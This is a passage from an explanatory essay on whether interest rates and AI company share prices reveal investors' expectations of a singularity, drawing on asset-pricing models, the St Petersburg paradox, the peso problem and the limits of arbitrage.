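Chow and colleagues checked whether real interest rates had predicted growth in the past, using inflation-protected bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The data go back to 1985 at the earliest and the periods overlap, so there are far fewer independent observations than data points. The growth rates were also those of ordinary rich economies, so applying the result to growth of 30% a year requires a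 long extrapolation.

They found no direct evidence that a risk of extinction raises interest rates, so they looked at how individuals respond to news about their own lifespans. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show how much a shared risk would change an economy's interest rate.

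The essay then converted AI forecasts into interest rates. Its main case used probabilities from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which imply a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. It assumed that transformative AI would have a 15% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year. The model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI. The actual rate was lower than both. The essay noted that simple models of this kind often give rates that are too high, so it relied on the difference of about three percentage points between the two cases.

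| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Raising the assumed chance that transformative AI would cause extinction from 0% to 100% increased the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years and did not seem to put high odds on it even over 30 to 50 years. Either the markets were right, or interest rates were much too low and investors could profit by betting on a rise. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* disputes that such bets would correct interest rates.

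### What the later paper changed

By November 2023 the essay had become an academic paper. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, kept the main argument but set out more of the conditions under which it could fail. The most important is uncertainty about growth, which lowers the interest rate:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²Var

Var is the variance of growth, a measure of how widely growth might differ from what people expect. People who fear ending up poor save more, which lowers the real rate. With γ = 2, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 6% adds eight points to the real rate. If the standard deviation of growth (the square root of the variance) also rose from nearly zero to 20 percentage points, that would cancel the increase. A singularity might produce that much uncertainty, though few other technologies could.

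The paper also discusses people who mainly care about having more than their neighbours. Growth that raised everyone's income equally would not make an extra dollar less valuable to them. New products could also keep money valuable. If AI led to treatments that added decades to people's lives, someone with ten times today's income might still badly want more. In either case, expecting abundance might not raise interest rates, although the risk of extinction still would. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects to treating economic growth as a single thing.

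The paper compared real rates with professional forecasts of growth from up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their estimate of long-term growth by one percentage point, real rates tended to rise by 0.2 to 1 point, and by about 0.5 on average. Growth forecasts explained only a small part of the movement in interest rates. The paper was also meant to include evidence from patents that growth expectations cause rates to rise, but that section was unfinished in the November 2023 version. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version again finds a positive link between growth and medium-term real rates, whereas earlier research by others had found a modest or negative one.

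### Real interest rates in 2026

Real interest rates are now much higher than when the essay appeared. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that they had reached their highest level in more than a decade across major economies, as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) put the rise since 2021 at three to four percentage points. At the start of 2022, the US real rate was −0.4% for 30 years and around −1% for 10 years, so a rise of that size implies long-term rates of very roughly 2% to 3.6%.

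Halperin, now at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that each extra point of growth should add about one point to real rates. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have talked about growth of 5%, 10% or more, and Halperin thinks real rates would be near 10% if investors expected growth at the top of that range. Real rates are far below that. The average estimate in Halperin's own paper was lower than his rule, at about half a point. Even so, an extra eight points of growth would add four points to real rates. If investors expected that much growth, AI would have to account for the whole rise in real rates since 2021, and perhaps a little more.

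AI probably explains much less than that. Chow and colleagues thought that inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks' response to inflation were far more plausible reasons for the two-point rise in 2022. The natural rate is the level where short-term real rates settle after temporary disturbances have passed. Many estimates of it for the United States have risen by only about one point since 2020, and *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) considers news about AI as just one of the explanations.

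AI can also raise interest rates without anyone expecting a singularity, because companies have to borrow to build data centres. Horwich (2026) reports in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that this investment is pushing rates up, although weaker investment in housing is offsetting it for now. The American 10-year real rate rose by a third of a percentage point in the first half of 2026, which the strategist David Woo attributes to unexpectedly strong economic data, according to a Chinese-language article, *AI交易和高利率，下半年必须有一个先死？* (许, 2026). Real rates also rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, though Klein points out in the newsletter The Overshoot that they started from a higher level than today's.

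Taken at face value, real rates still suggest that investors don't expect explosive growth soon. Real rates have also tended to fall around the release of new AI models. Under the simple Ramsey rule, they would have risen if investors had seen the releases as good news about growth.

### Why good news can lower a share price

Higher interest rates reduce what investors will pay today for future profits. If investors expect a singularity to bring faster growth, the effect of higher rates can outweigh the growth in profits.

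If a company's payouts grow in line with the economy, the Ramsey rule supplies r in the earlier formula for steady growth, and the price as a multiple of next year's dividend is

1 / (r − g) = 1 / (ρ + (γ − 1)g)

With ρ = 1%, γ = 2 and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 5% and the multiple is 1 / 0.03, or about 33. If investors come to expect growth of 10%, the interest rate rises to 21% and the multiple falls to 1 / 0.11, or about 9. Every future dividend is larger than before, but the share loses roughly 70% of its value because its owners expect to be so rich that they value those dividends less.

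When γ is 1, the two effects cancel and the multiple stays at 100 whatever the growth rate. When γ is below 1, faster growth raises the price. Chow and colleagues say it is unsettled whether γ is above or below 1, because models of the whole economy often use values above 1 while models of asset prices typically use values below it. (They state the condition in terms of 1/γ, and one of their sentences reverses it.) One study they cite implies a γ of 10, which would make share prices fall steeply on good news about growth, but their own average estimate of about 0.5 would make prices rise.

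This applies to the average company. The profits of an AI laboratory that led a singularity could grow much faster than the economy, so its shares might rise while most others fell. In the worked example, a singularity brings shareholders about 67 times the company's ordinary value. If investors also consume ten times as much and γ is 1, that payout is worth as much to them as 6.7 times the ordinary value, which is still a large gain. A supplier whose profits rose only fivefold would be worth less in that future than in the ordinary one. Halperin similarly told Roytburg that real AGI could in theory make Nvidia's shares fall.

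### AI shares as insurance

If a singularity would make most investors poorer, they might want AI shares as insurance, even at a price that looks too high.

Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas developed the idea behind this in 2012. They studied displacement risk, the danger that new companies will take business and income from existing companies and workers. People can't protect themselves by buying shares in the newcomers, because many of them don't exist yet. Shares in fast-growing companies offer some protection, so investors accept lower average returns on them.

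*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) applies this to AI. In the model, the investors who set stock prices are ordinary households that also depend on wages. A separate group of AI owners holds private stakes in AI companies. Each year there is a small chance of a singularity, which raises total consumption by 50% but halves the households' share of it. Households therefore consume 25% less than they otherwise would. In the model, γ is 4, so m is 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2.

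AI companies initially pay 15% of all dividends, and a singularity raises this share to 32%. Total dividends also rise by half, so AI dividends grow to 3.2 times their original size and other companies' dividends to 1.2 times. AI shares therefore pay the most when households are short of money. The table gives the resulting prices as multiples of the yearly dividend.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI multiple ÷ other multiple |
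|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

A 1% yearly chance of a singularity is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as other shares, relative to their dividends. The risk of extinction narrows this gap, because AI shares are useless as insurance against a singularity that nobody survives.

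Most of this premium arises because markets are incomplete, meaning that investors can't buy everything they would need to protect themselves. Households in the model can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that are unlisted or don't yet exist. If they could, they would share fully in the gains and consume 50% more after a singularity. The weight would then be 1.5 to the power of −4, or about 0.2, instead of 3.2. Anthropic's flotation let the public buy some equity of this kind, but only 980 million shares, about 5% of the fully diluted total.

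Government policy matters as much as access to shares. In a larger singularity that Chen considers, total output rises tenfold but households' share of it falls by 95%, so their consumption halves and m is 16. AI shares are then so valuable as insurance that they have no finite price in the model. If the government taxed the AI owners at 30%, wasted about a quarter of the revenue and gave the rest to households, they would still end up with 3.5 times their original consumption, and m would fall below 0.01.

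An AI system generated most of the paper. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote a 1.5-page outline and a set of tests. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then derived the results, wrote the code and drafted the text, while other agents checked their work. Chen picked the best of five drafts for further work and corrected a few errors by hand. In the preface, Chen says that one result, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as written because the outline had a flaw that the checking agents missed. The share prices in the table don't depend on that result.

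The size of the premium depends on Chen's choice of inputs. With γ at 2 instead of 4, m would be about 1.8 and the insurance would be worth much less. As supporting evidence, Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015. Chen accepts that this is only suggestive, partly because technology companies' earnings also grew faster.

Displacement could also make real interest rates a poor guide to what investors expect. In one model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. People who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer even as the economy booms, so they save more. Real rates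 could then be low even when many people believe transformative AI is near. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion using a different model, in which people race to build up wealth before AI arrives and interest rates rise well in advance.

Chow and colleagues anticipated the problem of inequality and replied that asset prices mainly reflect the wishes of the wealthiest people, so the expected winners would still push interest rates up by saving less. They also doubted that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting almost everyone. Their first reply fails if the winners are founders who can't easily sell or borrow against their stakes, or people who have not yet started their companies. The value of m therefore depends a great deal on who sets the price.

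### The worked example with different weights

With the weight included, the implied probability of a singularity in the worked example is

p = (price − V) / (mX − V)

X is already discounted at the ordinary interest rate, and m accounts for the effect of higher interest rates in a boom. Raising the discount rate as well would count that effect twice.

The price is still $1.75 trillion, V is $1.5 trillion and X is $100 trillion if shareholders capture everything. With m = 0.1, the payout is worth $10 trillion to investors, and the implied probability is 0.25 / (10 − 1.5), or about 2.9%. With m = 4, the payout is worth $400 trillion, and the implied probability is about 0.06%. The first probability is nearly fifty times the second, although the price and the technology are the same.

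| Capture share | m = 4 | m = 1 | m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.06% | 0.25% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 2.9% | No probability fits |

In the last case, shareholders receive $10 trillion, but investors value it at only $1 trillion, which is less than the company's ordinary value. The share price would therefore fall if a singularity became more likely. If the probability rose from 1% to 10%, the company's value would fall from about $1.5 trillion to $1.45 trillion, even though a singularity would pay shareholders nearly seven times the company's ordinary value.

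The weight m also weakens the earlier argument that a 10% chance of a singularity was hard to reconcile with the first-day price. Assuming full capture, someone with that belief should have valued the company at $11.35 trillion if m = 1, but at $2.35 trillion if m = 0.1. Assuming an ordinary value of about $0.8 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion would bring the lower valuation down to the actual price.

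The capture share (c) and the weight (m) probably rise and fall together, so some combinations in the table are more plausible than others. If competition passes most of the gains to customers, or governments tax and redistribute them, shareholders capture little but investors still become richer, so both c and m are low. If a few companies keep nearly all the gains while most people lose their wages, both are high. With full capture and m = 4, a 10% chance of a singularity would make the company worth more than $41 trillion. The actual price is therefore much stronger evidence against a 10% chance of a singularity in which a few companies keep the gains than against a 10% chance of one whose benefits are widely shared.

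## How a small chance of a vast payoff enters a valuation

In the worked example, a singularity had only one possible payoff, $100 trillion. A real one might pay shareholders anything from nothing to many times that amount. The largest payoffs can account for most of the average, even if they are very unlikely. In some models they make the average infinite, so it is unclear whether such a company has an expected value at all.

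### The St Petersburg game

In 1713 the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli proposed a game that seems to be worth an infinite amount. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes it, a player flips a fair coin until it lands tails. The prize is $2 if tails comes on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The 1/2 chance of winning $2 adds $1 to the expected value, the 1/4 chance of winning $4 adds another $1, and so does each larger prize. The expected value is therefore infinite, yet people typically offer between $2 and $25 to play.

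Shapley (1972) argued in *The Petersburg Paradox* that no rational person would believe the promised payoff. Suppose the bank running the game has $100 trillion and hands over all of it if the prize is larger. The expected value is then only about $47. If the bank has ten times as much money, the expected value rises by only about $3, because the extra prizes are so unlikely.

Even the $47 comes mostly from prizes of at least $16.8 million, and the chance of winning one that large is about one in 8 million. Someone who paid $47 to play would lose money in 31 games out of 32. Someone who watched a thousand games would typically see an average prize of a little over $10, and might reasonably think $47 was far too much to pay.

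In *Growth Stocks and the Petersburg Paradox* (1957), the economist David Durand adapted the game to describe a growing company. The player receives a payment each round until the game stops, and each payment is a fixed percentage larger than the last. The possibility that the game will stop reduces the expected value of future payments in the same way as discounting, and a 91% chance of continuing is equivalent to a required return of about 10%. The expected winnings therefore follow the earlier formula for steady growth, next year's dividend divided by (r − g).

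At a required return of 10%, a share whose dividends grow by 8% a year is worth 50 times next year's dividend. At 9% growth it is worth 100 times that dividend, and at 9.9%, 1,000 times. Once growth reaches 10%, each year's dividend is worth at least as much today as the one before it, so the sum of these present values has no limit. Graham (1957) quoted Durand's conclusion that "the growth-stock problem offers no great hope of a satisfactory solution".

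### Why uncertain growth raises a price

Uncertainty about a company's long-run growth rate makes its shares more valuable. Suppose investors require a 10% annual return and think dividends are equally likely to grow at 4% or 9% a year forever. A share is worth about 17 times next year's dividend in the first case and 100 times in the second, so the average is about 58. If investors were sure that dividends would grow at the average rate of 6.5%, the share would be worth about 29 times next year's dividend.

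The price rises because fast growth compounds. After 50 years, dividends would be about 7 times their starting level at 4% growth and 74 times at 9%, an average of 41. Steady growth of 6.5% would make them only 23 times as large. A price of 58 times the dividend still correctly estimates expected payouts, but an observer who assumed investors were certain about growth would conclude that they expected 8.3% a year.

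Pastor and Veronesi (2004) used this idea in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* to ask whether the prices of American technology shares had been irrational. The Nasdaq index, which contains many of these shares, peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. By October 2002 it had fallen back to 1,114, its level in August 1996.

At the peak, Nasdaq companies were worth 8.55 times their book value, which is the value of shareholders' stakes as recorded in the companies' accounts. Pastor and Veronesi assumed that these companies would earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than older companies did, for an expected 20 years until competition ended the advantage. They also assumed that investors wanted an extra return of 3% a year for holding shares in general. Under these assumptions, the companies would have been worth 4.87 times book value if investors had been certain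 about their average profitability. Uncertainty about that average, with a standard deviation of 3.38 percentage points, was enough to raise the multiple to 8.55.

To check whether that much uncertainty was plausible, they looked at how much share prices moved. Their model predicted an annual volatility of 47%, close to the actual figures of 41% in March 2000 and 47% over the whole year. Without the uncertainty it predicted only about 25%. This is useful evidence, but speculation could also have made prices both high and volatile.

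The prices of individual companies depended on unlikely successes. Under the beliefs that matched Yahoo's share price, its book value had a one-in-ten chance of growing at least 46-fold by 2014 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of growing at least 144-fold. Yahoo also had a 1-in-152 chance of being as profitable over the next 12 years as Microsoft had been over the previous 12. Amazon's share price was harder to justify. Even with a great deal of uncertainty, the model could match it only if Amazon's profitability exceeded that of older companies by about 10 percentage points a year. Amazon went on to become one of the world's most valuable companies, while Yahoo sold its main business in 2017 for less than $5 billion.

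The model can also account for much of the crash. Nasdaq companies' return on book value fell from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000. Because investors had been so uncertain, this news should have changed their expectations sharply. The model predicted that the ratio of market value to book value would fall from 6.9 to 3.4 during 2000, and it actually fell to 3.5. Pastor and Veronesi claimed only that the prices could be explained without assuming investors were irrational, not that investors were fully rational.

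### Why prices rise and then fall in a technological revolution

A successful technology can also make share prices fall. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pastor and Veronesi (2005) modelled an economy in which companies try a new technology on a small scale before the rest of the economy decides whether to adopt it. At first, success or failure makes little difference to investors' total wealth, so they demand little extra return for the risk. Good news about the technology then raises both expected profits and the share price.

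The same news makes it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Investors' total wealth would then depend on how well it works, and the shares would pay most when investors were already rich. In the pricing rule, the state weight m falls in the futures where the technology does best. Eventually this effect outweighs the higher expected profits, and the share price falls even though the technology is succeeding.

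They simulated 50,000 histories of this economy, and it adopted the technology in about 2% of them. In those histories, the new companies' valuations on average rose and then fell for about five years. Investors in the model could not have predicted the fall, because they didn't yet know they were living through a technological revolution.

Two real cases show similar patterns. Between 1997 and 2002, the tendency of Nasdaq shares to move with the rest of the market doubled, as the model predicts. This tendency also rose sharply in the 1850s for American railway shares, which fell further than other shares before and during 1857. However, a financial panic also struck in 1857, and two revolutions are too few to rule out other explanations.

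In October 2025, Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* applied this work to AI and concluded that the ratios of AI share prices to earnings or book value will fall as AI's economic significance becomes clearer. This assumes that successful AI would make investors richer, whereas in Chen's model it makes them poorer, so the ratios would rise.

### What stops the average from becoming infinite

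A company can't grow faster than the economy forever. Suppose a company will pay $10 billion in dividends next year, its dividends grow by 12% a year, and investors require a 10% annual return. Durand's formula then gives no finite value. But if world output is $100 trillion and grows by 3% a year, the dividends would exceed world output after about 110 years. If they then grew only as fast as the economy, the company would be worth about $4 trillion today. That is still far too high, since it assumes one company's dividends could equal the output of the whole world.

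A singularity could greatly raise this limit, but buyers also have limited wealth and are reluctant to risk much of it on a long shot. An investor with $100,000 and a curvature (γ) of 1 would pay at most about $920 for a ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $1 billion, even though its expected value is $1 million. If the prize were $1 trillion, they would pay at most about $1,600.

The stock market softens this limit by dividing large risks among many people. If a million investors each bought a millionth of the billion-dollar ticket, each could win $1,000, and together they would pay close to its expected value. Spreading the risk works less well for a payoff of $100 trillion, which is so large compared with the world's wealth that it could make investors much richer even if the shares were widely held. That would lower m. If γ is 1 and investors' consumption rises in proportion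 to the payoff, making the payoff ten times larger doesn't increase what they will pay today.

### Fat tails and catastrophes

The value of γ also determines whether extreme gains or extreme losses can produce infinite values. Utility measures how good an outcome is for someone, and investors in these models maximise expected utility. If γ is 1 or less, utility can rise without limit. The mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that any investor with such unlimited utility would place an infinite value on some version of the St Petersburg game. If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, but it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A small chance of near-total ruin can then make expected utility minus infinity.

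In *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, Geweke (2001) showed how easily this can happen in the standard model, where γ is the same at every level of consumption. Whether expected utility exists can depend on the assumed probabilities or on what people knew beforehand.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) models people who use a limited number of past observations to estimate how much future consumption might fall. If growth followed a normal distribution and they knew how widely it varied, extreme falls would be too improbable to matter. But they have to estimate the variation, and can't rule out that it is much larger than past observations suggest. This gives their forecast a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme outcome shrinks slowly as the outcome gets worse.

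With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. Even if the larger fall is 32 times less likely, it adds more to the dollar's expected value, because it makes the dollar 100 times more valuable than the smaller fall does. In a fat-tailed forecast of this kind, a fall to a ten-thousandth might be another 32 times less likely, but it multiplies the dollar's value by another 10,000. Ever larger falls keep adding more, so the expected value of a guaranteed future dollar is infinite. More observations make the extreme falls less likely, but the expected value remains infinite after any finite number of them.

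Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, he put a limit on how bad the end of civilisation could be, much as governments put a value on preventing one death. The results then depend heavily on that limit.

*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) reviews the replies. Several economists objected that an infinite value for the first dollar moved into the future doesn't mean that people should move all their money there. They argued that once people have set aside a reasonable sum, they are safe from ruin and the next dollar has a finite value. Millner agreed with the mathematics but pointed out that the argument requires a completely safe way to move wealth into the future, which may not exist in a climate catastrophe.

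Other critics denied that the tail was fat. They argued that physics limits how much the planet can warm in any finite period, and different assumptions about what people know beforehand can also produce a thin tail. Millner replied that consumption could reach zero at a high but finite temperature, which would bring the problem back.

Millner was more persuaded by objections to the utility function. If utility has a lower limit, catastrophes can't make expected utility infinitely negative, but someone must still decide how bad a catastrophe would be. Weitzman (2011) replied to critics that he was far more committed to his basic ideas about catastrophes than to the particular mathematics.

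The dismal theorem applies less directly to shares than to a guaranteed payment. Shares pay nothing after human extinction, so the theorem affects their valuation only if they keep paying when their owners are close to ruin, as they do in the more extreme versions of Chen's model.

Even the ordinary version of that model comes close to giving AI shares an infinite price. With no risk of extinction, raising the yearly chance of a singularity from 1% to 2% increases the multiple for AI shares from 26.5 to about 110. Above roughly 2.8%, the price becomes infinite and the model no longer describes a possible market, because investors couldn't pay it.

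### Does such a company have an expected value?

Someone who says that an AI laboratory has no expected value might mean that the value is infinite, unknowable, or too sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. No real company has an infinite expected value, because resources and investors' wealth are limited.

The claim that nobody can know the expected value is closer to the truth. Suppose one analyst gives a singularity a 0.1% chance and expects shareholders to receive $2 trillion if it happens, so she values this part of the company at $2 billion. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects them to receive $1,000 trillion, so he values it at $100 trillion. Each valuation follows from the analyst's beliefs, but with no past singularities to learn from, neither analyst can show that the other is wrong. Some theorists whom Millner cites think people shouldn't use expected utility at all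 when they don't know the probabilities.

Sensitivity to assumptions is a problem even for someone who has settled on a single set of beliefs. In the table, the smallest possible payoff is 1, and the chance of receiving at least x is 1/xᵃ. A lower a gives the distribution a fatter tail, meaning that very large payoffs are more likely.

| Value of a | Chance of a payoff of at least 1,000 | Average payoff | Average if no payoff can exceed 1 million |
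|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 1 in 4,000 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 11 | 8.5 |
| 1.05 | 1 in 1,400 | 21 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Infinite | 15 |

Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether an unprecedented event has a chance of 1 in 1,400 or 1 in 2,000, but the average payoff is nearly twice as large in the first case. Limiting the largest payoff removes the infinite result and makes the average less sensitive to the probability, but the average then depends on the limit chosen.

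Pastor and Veronesi's introductory example is just as sensitive to small changes in its assumptions. Investors require a 20% return, and the share is worth 50 times its dividend. If investors are certain about growth, it must be 18% to justify that price. If they consider a range of growth rates equally likely, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, average growth of 13.06% is enough. But the top of that range is 19.99%, barely below the required return. With the same spread, the share would be worth only 38 times its dividend if average growth were 13%, and would have no finite value if it were 13.08%. The full model avoids this by assuming that competition eventually ends unusually high profits.

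A company like this has an expected value, but the figure can reflect an analyst's assumptions about extreme outcomes more than it reflects the company. This problem is smaller when m or the capture share is low, because extreme outcomes then contribute less to the price.

### The peso problem

Past data can be misleading when used to test whether investors have overestimated a rare event. Mexico fixed the peso at 12.5 to the US dollar from 1954 until 1976. In the early 1970s, interest rates were higher in Mexico than in the United States, so people who lent in pesos seemed to be earning an easy profit. In 1976 Mexico let the peso fall, and it lost more than a third of its value. The higher interest rates had compensated lenders for this risk. Economists now call it a peso problem when prices look wrong in past data because a rare event that investors rightly feared or hoped for did not occur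 in that period.

Suppose an AI share has a 1% chance each year of a singularity that would make it worth ten times as much, and investors require an average return of 10%. Because the possible singularity provides part of that average, the share needs to return only about 1% in a year without one. After 30 years without a singularity, $100 invested in the AI share would have become $135, while $100 in an ordinary share returning 10% would have become about $1,745. If the 1% estimate was right, there was a 74% chance that those 30 years would pass without a singularity, so the AI share's poor return would be only weak evidence that buying it was a mistake.

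Decades without a singularity provide some evidence about its yearly chance. If that chance had been 10%, the probability of 30 years without one would have been only about 4%. But the record barely helps distinguish a 1% chance from a 2% chance, since even a 2% chance would produce 30 years without a singularity 55% of the time. Older data are even less useful if the chance has changed. A singularity was hardly possible with the computers of the 1990s, so its absence then is almost no evidence about its probability now.

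This also applies to the claim Tobias Baumann examined in 2016, that superintelligent AI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. It did not arrive, but anyone who believed the claim would have thought that outcome 90% likely, so it doesn't show that investors were right to reject the claim.

A risk of extinction creates the opposite illusion. If shares have a 1% chance each year of losing all their value, investors who require an average return of 10% need about 11.1% in every year that humanity survives. Anyone who later studies those returns will see only the years without extinction, so the shares will seem to have been too cheap.

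## Why traders might not correct a wrong price

Anyone who thinks a singularity is much more likely than prices suggest has a reason to buy. In the worked example, one trader puts the chance at 10%, expects shareholders to capture everything and gives money its usual weight, and so values the company at $11.35 trillion. Its market value is $1.75 trillion, so the trader expects to get back about $6.50 for every dollar spent.

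According to the efficiency argument, such an opportunity can't last, because the trader's own buying raises the price. A few well-informed people can move the price even if most investors are poorly informed, using their own money or money they borrow or raise from others who want a share of the profit. People who trade on mistaken beliefs lose money and so have less influence on prices. Milton Friedman made a version of this last point in *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates* (1953), arguing that speculators who push prices the wrong way must on average buy high and sell low. If public evidence supported a 10% chance of this singularity, the argument goes, somebody would already have bought until the price reflected it.

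Traders can correct a wrong price only if a suitable trade exists, it pays while the money is still useful, and they can hold their position until then. Over the longer run, traders who are right must also make more money than those who are wrong.

### Finding a trade

Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic shares, but betting that a share is overpriced is harder. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. The lender charges a fee and can usually demand the shares back at any time, and the short seller must put up collateral. A buyer can lose only what they paid, but a short seller's losses have no limit. Someone who shorted Anthropic at its closing price of $81.91 on 24 November would have been down 50% when the shares reached $123.20 less than two weeks later.

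The economist Edward Miller argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977) that these costs let optimists set the price. Suppose 100 investors value a share at amounts spread evenly between $50 and $150, and there are only enough shares for 20 of them. The 20 most optimistic investors will own all the shares, and if nobody can sell short, the other 80 can only stay away. The price will then be about $130, although the average valuation is $100. If the valuations spread out to between $20 and $180, the average is still $100 but the price rises to about $148.

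Miller thought this could explain why newly listed shares tend to do badly. Opinions about a new company vary widely at first, then converge as it builds up a record, and the price falls towards the average valuation. That fits the 21% shortfall in Ritter's figures, but so do other explanations.

Anthropic seems close to the situation Miller described. People disagree enormously about its future, and it sold only about 5% of its shares, which probably leaves few for short sellers to borrow. If optimists set its price, the price overstates what the average investor believes, and the low implied probabilities in the worked example become harder to explain. Someone who values the company at $11.35 trillion should be willing to pay about $630 a share, but the price at the first day's close was $97. At that price, all 980 million shares in the offering were worth about $95 billion. People who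 valued the company that highly could have bought every one of them if they had that much to spend and existing owners weren't selling. Either they had much less than $95 billion between them, or they didn't want so much of their money in one company, or they expected the payoff to be worth far less to them than $11.35 trillion implies.

Some beliefs give traders no reliable way to profit. Suppose investors ignore the risk of extinction and price the company at its ordinary value of $1.5 trillion, while one trader thinks extinction has a 10% chance and the right price is $1.35 trillion. If the trader shorted the shares and humanity died out, nobody would be left to collect. The shares would still be worth $1.5 trillion if humanity survived. The trader can profit only if other investors become frightened before any extinction, so the price could stay 11% too high indefinitely.

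### Whether the money comes in time

The same difficulty is central to a dispute about interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if markets were underrating transformative AI, investors could profit by betting that real interest rates would rise. Their critics reply that this bet ties up a trader's money until the money is worthless.

These critics accept, for the sake of argument, that transformative AI would either kill everyone or make everyone rich. They imagine an asset that pays $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. The payment would be of no use to its owner, so nobody would buy the asset on the last day before the arrival. Investors a day earlier can foresee this, so they won't buy it either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the present. The only reason to buy the asset is the hope of selling it to someone who hasn't thought this through.

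A bet on interest rates is a little different, because rates could rise before transformative AI arrives. But the critics say rates would rise early only if a great many ordinary people came to expect transformative AI and saved less. A well-informed investor who is sure that money will soon lose its value should spend more now, but one person's spending has no visible effect on interest rates. Even if a million people who believed this each saved $10,000 less a year, saving would fall by only $10 billion, out of a world total of more than $25 trillion a year. On this view, interest rates reflect the expectations of savers in rich countries more than the judgement of the best-informed traders.

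But prices can move well before a singularity. If the 30-year real interest rate rises from 1.6%, its level at the end of 2022, to 2.6%, an inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses about a quarter of its value. A rise of three percentage points, the effect Chow and colleagues calculated in their main case, would cut the bond's value by 58%. A trader who had shorted the bond could take the profit and spend it years before any singularity. Investors who foresaw the demand for AI chips and bought Nvidia early have already made fortunes this way. They only needed AI to keep improving and other investors to raise their forecasts of Nvidia's sales.

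The day-by-day argument also fails unless everyone is certain that money will become worthless. Many investors who expect transformative AI soon think there is a reasonable chance that property rights will survive and wealth will still matter. An asset that pays out in that case is worth something even on the last day.

This answer works, but a trader who wants the profit early must be right about AI and also right that others will agree in time. Prices can also move for unrelated reasons. A trader who bet on higher real rates in January 2023 has probably made money, although AI seems to explain only a small part of the rise.

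In the worked example, if money after a singularity is worth a tenth as much to the trader (m = 0.1), a 10% chance makes the company worth $2.35 trillion, only 34% more than its price. The trader can enjoy that gain in the ordinary world only if other investors come to agree and bid up the price. The table shows how much the gain would add to the shares' normal yearly return, depending on how long that takes.

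| Years until other investors agree | Extra yearly return if m = 0.1 | Extra yearly return if m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 549% |
| 3 | 10% | 87% |
| 5 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

An extra 3% a year is a poor reward for a trader who puts a large part of their wealth into a share that recently rose by 50% in less than two weeks and could fall as fast. If nobody else agrees with the trader before the singularity comes, their money grows 57-fold, but each dollar is then worth a tenth as much, so the gain is effectively 5.7-fold. If it becomes clear that no singularity is coming, the company's shares are worth $1.5 trillion and the trader has lost 14%.

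A low m therefore also weakens the incentive to correct a wrong price. But traders won't all have the same m. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI, or who wants money to influence how a singularity goes, might value a dollar in that future more than a dollar now, and would have the strongest reason to buy.

### The challenge to short the market

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe why they aren't short the market. He argues that shorting shares would be insurance rather than gambling if they believe what they say. Few of them make such bets, which he takes as a sign that they haven't thought their position through.

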